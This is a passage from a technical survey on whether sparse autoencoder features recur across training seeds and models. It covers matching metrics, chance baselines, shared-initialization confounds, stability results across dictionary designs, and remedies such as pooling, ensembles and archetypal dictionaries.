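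One-to-one matching rules this out. It gives every latent of $A$ a different partner in $B$ and chooses the assignment $\pi$ with the highest average similarity:

$$H(A, B) = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possibility. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose a variant called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

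$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Despite its name, this score compares decoder directions and does not correlate activations. The absolute value makes opposite directions count as a perfect match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for dictionaries and drops it only for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary. Keeping the sign makes sense for the dictionaries described earlier, because an active latent is always positive and so always moves the reconstruction the same way along its decoder direction.

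Researchers count recurring features by setting a similarity threshold, most often 0.7, because an average does not show how many features recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count a feature as recurring in another dictionary if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same rule. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents and both similarities reach 0.7.

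When researchers train dictionaries from many seeds, they can score each feature separately. Gerasimov and colleagues score a feature by the fraction of the other dictionaries that contain a match for it. They call the feature stable if this fraction is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

### An example with three features

Suppose dictionary $A$ has unit vectors in a plane at 0, 50 and 120 degrees, and dictionary $B$ has unit vectors at 10, 65 and 200 degrees. The cosine similarities are as follows.

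| | B: 10° | B: 65° | B: 200° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0° | 0.98 | 0.42 | −0.94 |
| A: 50° | 0.77 | 0.97 | −0.87 |
| A: 120° | −0.34 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.57, so the mean maximum cosine similarity is 0.84. But the vectors at 50 and 120 degrees both have the 65-degree vector as their nearest neighbour. One-to-one matching pairs it with the 50-degree vector, so the 120-degree vector is paired with the one at 200 degrees and the average drops to 0.71. Two of the three pairs have a similarity above 0.7, so two of the three features count as shared, at least by their decoder directions.

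The nearest-neighbour score also depends on which dictionary one starts from. The highest values in the three columns are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.17, which average 0.71. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post on dictionaries for GPT-2, notes this asymmetry. PW-MCC gives 0.81 because it ignores signs, so the best assignment pairs the 50-degree vector with the one at 200 degrees, which points in almost the opposite direction. Two pairs again exceed 0.7, but not the same two as before.

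In large dictionaries, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters much less. Paulo and Belrose found that it hardly changed the fraction of features counted as shared, because one-to-one matching pairs most latents with their nearest neighbour anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of features matched under the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

### How much agreement comes from chance?

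A score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because three random directions in a plane would score 0.61 on average ($6/\pi^2$). Chance agreement shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. In a space of that size, the closest of 32,768 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with a given direction. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore practically impossible by chance, but it is still a loose match, because the two directions are about 46 degrees apart.

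*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a chance level next to its own results, which is the similarity of two random dictionaries of the same size. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a chance level for every measure it uses. It finds that after limited training, the reconstruction error can appear to have settled while the similarity of decoder directions is still within 1.5% of chance.

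Random directions can be too weak a baseline. Activations often cluster around a mean far from zero, so vectors near them all point roughly the same way. Brzozowski and Chung sorted activations of the language model Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall mean. A dictionary whose directions stay close to the data would look stable for this reason alone, unless the researchers subtract the mean first.

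As a more realistic baseline, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and found far fewer stable features than in the trained model. Raising the threshold lowered the share of stable features but did not change which dictionary designs were more stable, so comparisons between designs are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Shared starting weights

Two dictionaries can also match because they started training from the same values. *Gemma Scope* (2024) presents a large collection of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, whose decoder directions start from random values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the collection used the same random seed. Dictionaries of the same size for the same model would therefore have started with identical directions. If a latent moves little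 during training, it will match its counterpart in the other dictionary whether or not the model contains such a feature. Paulo and Belrose think the close matches another team found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depend on this shared seed.

Brzozowski and Chung showed how large the effect can be by examining archetypal dictionaries, which build each direction as a mixture of typical activations. Their inventors had reported that these dictionaries were unusually stable. Every run started from the same decoder directions, so Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK dictionaries a shared start too. The table converts the distances Brzozowski and Chung reported to average one-to-one similarities.

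| Dictionary | DINOv2 (image model) | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, different starts | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The ordinary dictionaries with a shared starting point agreed more than the archetypal ones. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal dictionaries different starting points, they became more alike during training, but more slowly than ordinary ones. The image test used only pictures of rabbits and the language test only one layer, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over. A simple remedy is to measure the distance between dictionaries throughout training. If they begin far apart and move together, the data must be pulling them towards the same features. If the distance is zero from the first step, their final agreement is no evidence that the data had this effect.

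What researchers mean by a different seed also matters. Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights but kept the training data order fixed, while the paper that introduced archetypal dictionaries changed the data order but kept the starting directions fixed.

### Features in separately trained models

Comparing directions makes sense only if both dictionaries use the same coordinates, as they do for the same layer of the same model. Separately trained models don't share coordinates. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post, reports that the residual streams of models trained from different seeds differ by what looks like a random rotation.

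Suppose the features in dictionary $B$ stay the same, but $B$ belongs to a second model whose coordinates are turned by 90 degrees. Its vectors now lie at 100, 155 and 290 degrees. The nearest-neighbour score falls from 0.84 to 0.64, close to the chance level of 0.61, and the one-to-one score falls from 0.71 to 0.60. In the one-to-one matching, every vector in $A$ gets a new partner, and the only pair above 0.7 is a false match between the 120-degree vector and the former partner of the 50-degree vector.

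One solution is to estimate the rotation and undo it. In the Procrustes method, researchers run both models on the same text and collect their activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token. They then find the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that brings the tables closest together:

$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F^2$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared differences between the rotated table and the other one. In the example, a correct estimate would turn $B$ back by 90 degrees and restore all the original scores. But a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers, so researchers need to fit it on some texts and test it on others. They should also fit it to activations rather than to the dictionaries they want to compare. Choosing the rotation that makes $A$ and $B$ agree best would turn $B$ 34 degrees too far and give a one-to-one score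 of 0.85, although the true alignment gives 0.71.

Researchers can also compare latents by when they are active instead of by direction, which requires no common coordinates. They run the same inputs through both models and correlate the activations of each latent in one dictionary with those of each latent in the other. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that an activation measure and decoder similarity largely agree for similar features in one model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) recorded each latent's average activation on 50,000 images and matched latents by those records. Several methods of finding features ranked in the same order of consistency as when latents were matched by direction.

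Activation measures depend on the inputs. If all the legal text in a sample is American, a latent for legal citations and a latent for American legal citations will be active on the same tokens. Their activations would differ only on legal text from another country.

### Comparing explanations and effects

Researchers can also compare what latents seem to mean. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and pairs near 0.1 scored 1.7. The ratings support the use of cosine similarity, but explanations are weak evidence by themselves. A vague label such as "punctuation marks" fits many latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from the GPT-2 with random weights could also get high-scoring explanations.

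A more demanding approach is to change the model and see whether both features have the same effect. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features from different layers by the sets of activations in which they appear. It then checks each match by replacing one feature with the other, according to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026).

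Li's own test removes a feature instead. Working with two image models, Li subtracts a feature's contribution from one layer and records the change in the model's output, $\delta$. Li then does the same with the matched feature from another dictionary seed, which gives the change $\delta'$, and calculates the error

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

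The sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which is the error when the second change has the same direction as the first but half the size. The share of pairs that passed varied widely between settings, but none passed when Li shuffled the partners at random.

The test detects false matches that a comparison of decoder directions would miss. Li copied dictionaries so that every latent kept its decoder direction but received another latent's encoder direction. Each latent and its copy had a decoder similarity of 1, but every pair failed the test because the two latents were active in different parts of the images.

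Li also derives a formula for the same error at the edited layer, before the rest of the model has run:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over all the image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the latents are active in the same places and equally strongly, $\rho$ and $r$ are both 1. A pair at the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$ then has an error of 0.6, more than twice the limit of 0.25. No pair with $c$ below 0.87 can get under that limit, whatever the value of $r$. This layer error correctly predicted the result of the full test for nearly all of Li's pairs. A threshold of 0.7 may be good enough for finding features with similar descriptions, but it is too low for model editing that relies on two features being interchangeable.

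All these rules match a feature to a single partner, but a feature may have none because the other dictionary splits it among several latents. Li therefore also tried replacing one feature with a combination of up to eight. Gerasimov and colleagues compared whole groups by taking the main directions among one dictionary's unstable features and measuring how much of the variation among another dictionary's unstable features they captured. Groups can match even when their individual features do not, for example when two dictionaries span the same plane with different pairs of vectors.

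### Comparing circuits

Within a single model, every connection has a fixed identity, so researchers can compare two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ by counting the connections they share. The Jaccard index is

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If each circuit consists of $k$ connections picked at random from $E$, they share $k^2/E$ on average and contain about $2k - k^2/E$ different connections in total. The chance level is therefore approximately

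$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/E}{2k - k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E - k}$$

Two random circuits of 200 connections each, drawn from a graph of 32,491 connections as in the adversarial training comparison described earlier, would share about 1.2 connections on average, for an index of 0.003. Almost any real overlap will exceed this. The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks is a fairer baseline, because some connections may matter for many tasks, which would make even those circuits overlap more than random ones.

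The index also depends on the sizes of the circuits. The two Llama circuits described earlier had 28 and 10 connections, so their index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller. It was 0.09, yet the circuits reproduced the model about equally well. But the indirect object circuit and the circuit found for the doubled name have an index of 0.92, although the original circuit behaved wrongly on the new sentences. The index measures whether a search selects the same parts, so it cannot replace a test of what the circuits do.

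A head's index has no meaning across separately trained models, because heads are numbered arbitrarily. Trott lists five kinds of correspondence, each of which supports a different kind of claim.

| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | All the models have heads that do X |
| Position | Heads that do X are about halfway through the layers |
| Development | Heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
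| Relations | Heads that do X are in the layer just after heads that do Y |
| Configuration | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott treats matching function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Circuits can also be compared by position, either absolute (layer 3) or relative (halfway through the model), but only relative position makes sense for models of different depths. Trott's best candidate for a general mechanism is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Trott cites evidence that induction heads in different models correspond in function, development, relations and relative position. The match in relations adds little because an induction head, by definition, works together with a head that attends to the previous token.

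These correspondences also need to be compared with chance. In a model with 12 layers, a randomly chosen head has a 1 in 12 chance of being in a given layer, and a 1 in 4 chance of being in that layer or one next to it, unless the layer is the first or last. A match in function is even easier to find by chance, because one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads will always score highest on any measure of what a head does. To claim that every model has a head with a particular function, researchers therefore need to set a minimum score before they look at the new models.

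## Do dictionaries trained from different seeds find the same features?

Changing only the dictionary seed is the mildest way to retest a feature, but it still changes some of the features in the dictionary as well as their order. This means a dictionary is not simply a list of the features a model uses. Published figures for the share of features that two dictionaries have in common range from 30% to more than 90%, depending on the dictionary's design, its size and the rule for counting a match.

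### Agreement between two runs and among nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary. Under this strict rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

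Most latents have either a close counterpart in the other dictionary or only a distant one. The similarities therefore form two clusters, and the split is not created by the threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose call latents without a counterpart "orphans".

They then trained seven more dictionaries and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, with some appearing in almost every run and others in almost none. The share found in only one run falls slowly as runs are added, and a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline better than one that approaches zero.

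Many orphans look like good features. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted which passages activate it. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some orphans also scored highly. One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent assigned to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary would probably never have reported the country-name feature.

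### How often a single feature comes back

With two dictionaries, a feature either recurs or doesn't, and nobody can tell whether it would do the same next time. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, and learned from a billion tokens in the same order. They took one dictionary as the anchor and defined the reappearance probability of its feature $i$ as

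$$p_i = \Pr\left(\max_j \cos(e_i, e_j^{(k)}) \ge 0.7\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in another dictionary $k$, trained from a random seed. The stability score from the previous section, the fraction of the other $N = 95$ dictionaries that contain a match, estimates this probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos(e_i, e_j^{(k)}) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

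The bracketed term is 1 if there is a match and 0 otherwise. Because the seeds are independent, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/N}$, which is at most about 5 percentage points for 95 comparisons.

Features reappeared with an average probability of about 0.75. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group returned in almost none. With cut-offs of 95% and 5% reappearance, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

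This 75% and Paulo and Belrose's 42% are estimates of the chance that a latent in one dictionary has a counterpart in another. Several differences could explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used dictionaries half the size, and worked on the residual stream of GPT-2 instead of the MLP output of Pythia. Nobody has changed these one at a time to measure how much each contributes.

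### What makes dictionaries agree more or less

Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work, including that of Braun and colleagues, had found more than 90% of latents shared between GPT-2 dictionaries with different seeds. Those dictionaries were smaller and were trained with the L1 penalty, the standard loss's penalty on the sum of activations. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, and that on GPT-2 the L1 dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones even at the same level of sparsity. The earlier figures are therefore compatible with the 42%, because they come from conditions that favor overlap.

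Training for longer increased the overlap, and allowing more active latents per token reduced it. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same two effects. As they increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that dictionaries diverge as they grow holds for some layers but not others.

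Dictionary design makes a large difference even when the model, layer and size are the same. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 at layer 7. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once.

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
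|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 dictionaries have almost no unstable features, but they reconstruct the activations less well at similar sparsity. An L1 dictionary with 91 active latents per token explains about the same variance as a TopK dictionary with 32. The L1 dictionary has far fewer unstable features, but a researcher has to read nearly three times as many latents to account for each token. JumpReLU offers a better tradeoff. A JumpReLU dictionary with 93 active latents explains as much variance as a TopK dictionary with 80, and has about a third as many unstable features.

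Researchers disagree about this ranking. *Position*, the 2025 preprint by Song and colleagues, found TopK and the closely related BatchTopK the most consistent of seven designs on Pythia-160M, well ahead of L1. Brzozowski and Chung note this conflict and mention one possible cause, that designs differ in how many dead latents they have. A dead latent never activates, so the data don't determine its direction. Averaging over all latents therefore lowers the score of designs with many dead ones. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the L1 dictionary did have an unusually large share of rarely active latents, and these contributed little to its score.

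### How much the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features to zero and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Removing the unstable features barely lowered the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. They found the same pattern when they inserted these reconstructions into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

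Stable and unstable features also differ in content. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar negations. Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 labelled examples, then gave it only the descriptions of 100 features, half of them stable. It correctly classified 88% as stable or unstable.

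This is good evidence that a typical unstable feature contributes little to average performance, but weaker evidence about any particular feature. A feature that is active on one token in 500 can hardly change an average over all tokens, but it may still determine the output on the tokens where it is active. The test also left out the 38% of features that were neither stable nor unstable by the chosen cut-offs. In an ordinary study with two seeds, the choice of second seed would determine whether many of these features counted as replicated.

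### The same plane with different axes

When a feature doesn't reappear in a dictionary trained from a different seed, the new dictionary may have missed something, or it may describe the same thing with different directions.

Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at 0 degrees and 15 degrees per hour, and that all hours are equally common in the text. Dictionary $A$ has three latents for this circle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary $B$ has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The decoder can only add positive amounts of each direction, but it can still reach any point on the circle by combining the two directions on either side of it. The table shows how each dictionary can rebuild 2 a.m., which is at 30 degrees.

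| Dictionary | Latents | Times they point to | How to rebuild 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0°, 120°, 240° | midnight, 8 a.m., 4 p.m. | 1.15 × midnight + 0.58 × 8 a.m. |
| $B$ | 60°, 180°, 300° | 4 a.m., noon, 8 p.m. | 1.15 × 4 a.m. + 0.58 × 8 p.m. |

Turning $A$ by 60 degrees gives $B$. Since the data look the same after that turn, the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and sparsity, and only the starting weights determine which one training produces. Each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary is 60 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual rule none of the three features recurs. One researcher would report a midnight feature and another a noon feature, and each label would fit the texts that activate its latent. Yet the directions in $A$ lie entirely in the plane that $B$ spans, so both training runs find the same plane.

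If two features never occurred together, the activations would instead lie only along two lines, at 0 and 90 degrees. A dictionary with those two directions would need one active latent per token, while a dictionary turned by 30 degrees would need two or leave an error. The training loss would then be lowest for the first pair of directions, so training from different seeds could find the same pair. Whether features recur therefore depends partly on how the activations are distributed, not just on how well the training went.

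Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions a group of decoder directions fills with the effective rank:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right)$$

Here $q_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the table of directions divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the directions spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular axes, the effective rank is $n$. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for equally large groups of stable features. The main directions of the unstable group in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable group in another, even though the individual features did not match.

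They then built artificial data with known features. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, while the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. The plane itself was more similar between seeds than expected by chance.

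The artificial data show that crowding is enough to cause instability, but a 450-dimensional space has far more room than a plane. Any 450 dimensions out of 768 capture 59% of a random direction on average, so much of the agreement between the unstable groups in GPT-2 could arise by chance. Reporting that baseline would make the comparison more convincing. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises from crowding.

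### Plausible explanations from random networks

Paulo and Belrose's orphans with good descriptions could be real features that most runs miss, though a good description may be weak evidence of that. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions, they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the average size and spread of the weights in the trained model. For others, they used the model as it was before training.

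They picked 100 latents at random from each dictionary and had a language model describe each one. They then showed the language model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the description. As a control, they gave every token a new random code each time it occurred, so that no latent could respond consistently to a word.

The control scored close to chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest model. The random networks probably scored this high because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time. A dictionary can pick up this regularity, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe correctly.

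Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the trained models this number grew from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks the latents mostly kept activating on only one or a few tokens. Dictionaries for trained models therefore contain something that dictionaries for random networks lack, but the usual explanation score does not detect it.

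Comparing seeds does distinguish trained weights from random ones, at least in GPT-2, where, as noted earlier, random weights left far fewer stable features. A feature that appears under every seed is therefore better supported than one that only has a good description. This doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because a dictionary could reliably recover a pattern in the text that later layers ignore. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the feature and check whether the output changes.

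### One correct dictionary or many useful ones?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. They point out that the training loss has many local minima and that different starting weights lead to different ones. They had no reason to expect perfect agreement between seeds, but they found less agreement than they thought likely.

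Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by changing the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they took latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary and added them one at a time to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already contained. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction.

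However, a larger dictionary can combine features that a smaller one keeps separate, as well as adding features the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser, although "blue" and "square" are the more basic parts. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

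Leask and colleagues did not study seeds here, but the example suggests one way seeds could matter. A dictionary with seven latents could represent the three colours, the three shapes and any one of the nine combinations. If all the combinations are equally common, only the starting weights determine which one the seventh latent represents.

By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that high consistency is attainable. The evidence is a theorem, results on artificial data, and a PW-MCC score of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on a language model. PW-MCC is the average similarity of decoder directions after one-to-one matching. The paper also argues that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity.

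The theorem covers an ideal case in which two dictionaries both rebuild a suitable set of activations perfectly, using at most $k$ latents for each activation. If neither dictionary can produce the same activation from two different combinations of $k$ latents, the dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scaling of their latents. This last condition fails for Gerasimov and colleagues' 20 features in a plane, where many different pairs add up to the same point, so the theorem is consistent with the instability they observed.

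Real dictionaries do not meet the theorem's other conditions either. It requires a dictionary to explain all of the variance, and none in the table above explains much more than 90%. The proof also uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations for a dictionary of $m$ latents with $k$ active at a time. With 16,384 latents, that is about 36 quadrillion activations even if $k$ is only two. This much data is sufficient but evidently not always necessary. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, with 16 true features and three active at once, the formula gives 940,800 examples. TopK dictionaries trained on 50,000 still matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for L1 dictionaries.

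That experiment gave the dictionary exactly as many latents as there were true features. When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 features, similarity to the true directions averaged 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows the right number of latents for a real model, so we should expect some mismatch.

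The score of 0.80 comes from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. For each design, Song and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest consistency over three runs. The score therefore shows what is attainable, and a dictionary whose settings were chosen for another purpose may be less consistent. Many features can also lack a counterpart even when the average is 0.80. About 17% of the matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active group.

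Song and colleagues accept that some features will never recur, but argue that even a decomposition valued only for its usefulness is worth more if its parts are stable. Paulo and Belrose could accept this. The disagreement is over how much of the instability comes from the dictionaries and how much from the activations. Better training should remove instability that comes from the dictionaries. But if a model stores something like the time of day on a circle, the activations have no correct axes to recover, and agreement between seeds would reflect a convention built into the training.

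On the same GPT-2 activations, the unstable share ranged from 0.3% to 11.8% across dictionary designs, which suggests that the dictionaries cause a good part of the instability. This evidence is not conclusive, because the most stable designs also explain less of the variance. They may be stable partly because they leave out the regions where the axes are ambiguous.

### Remedies and what they cost

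One way to get a more reproducible dictionary is to train several and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues go through the features of all the dictionaries and add each one to a pool only if its similarity to every feature already in the pool is below 0.7. They estimate how often each pooled feature recurs, put the 16,384 that recur most often into a new dictionary, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new dictionary has far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and explains almost as much variance. A dictionary built from the features that recur least often does worse than one trained from random weights for the same time.

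The main drawback of pooling is the computing needed to train the source dictionaries, though a modest number is enough. On standard tests, the pooled dictionary had slightly better descriptions than an ordinary one (0.850 against 0.818) but did slightly worse on two tests of removing selected information (0.258 against 0.269 and 0.090 against 0.107). The brief final training also moved some features towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues judged the pooled dictionary by how often its features appear in ordinary runs. Comparing two pools built from separate sets of seeds would be a more direct test.

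Gadgil and colleagues proposed ensembles in 2025, according to Gerasimov and colleagues. In bagging, the simpler version, researchers train dictionaries from different seeds and combine all their latents. In boosting, they train each new dictionary on the error that the previous ones left. Neither method has to make reconstruction worse. The squared error of an average of several reconstructions can't exceed the average of their squared errors, and boosting reduces the remaining error step by step. But the combined dictionary is larger and less sparse. Eight dictionaries with 16,384 latents each and 64 active per token become one with 131,072 latents and 512 active. A feature that every run finds appears eight times unless someone removes the copies.

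Other remedies restrict what a single dictionary can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, introduced the archetypal dictionaries mentioned earlier, whose decoder directions are mixtures of typical activations plus a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is a decoder direction, built as a mixture of cluster centres plus a correction. The centres, $C$, come from clustering the activations and stay fixed. Each row of $W$ gives the proportions of one mixture, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The correction, $\Lambda$, is limited in size so that every direction stays close to the data. On the image model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues reported an average similarity between runs of 0.927 for these dictionaries, against 0.542 for ordinary TopK dictionaries, with almost the same explained variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

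Brzozowski and Chung traced this advantage to a shared starting point. After training from different starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance between nearest neighbours (1 minus their cosine similarity) was larger for archetypal dictionaries, at about 0.35, than for ordinary ones, at 0.17. The archetypal dictionaries also reconstructed less accurately, explaining 54% of the variance in DINOv2 and 76% in Pythia-160M, compared with 57% and 94% for ordinary dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung used only one configuration, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal dictionaries on text.

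Starting every dictionary from the same cluster centres, with no other restriction, is an easy alternative. Dictionaries trained this way explained 57% and 91% of the variance in Brzozowski and Chung's tests, and researchers who share a starting point can reuse each other's labels. But as noted earlier, the resulting agreement is not evidence that a feature would also be found from a different starting point.

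Another approach is to order the latents, as Sophie Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe it, the first few latents must rebuild the activations as well as they can by themselves, then a slightly longer list must do so, and so on. Ordering prevents the latents from being shuffled, and it can also determine axes that were ambiguous. If the points in a plane spread further in one direction than in any other, the first latent has to take that direction. Ordering would not help in the time-of-day example, because all directions around the circle are equally good for the first latent.

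Requiring a short list of latents to reconstruct well by itself leaves less freedom to optimise the full list, so reconstruction with the full list will probably be somewhat worse. The closest measurement is for HierarchicalTopK, which applies a similar requirement to the latents active on each token but does not give the whole dictionary a fixed order. At 64 active latents, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, which reduced instability but lowered explained variance substantially.

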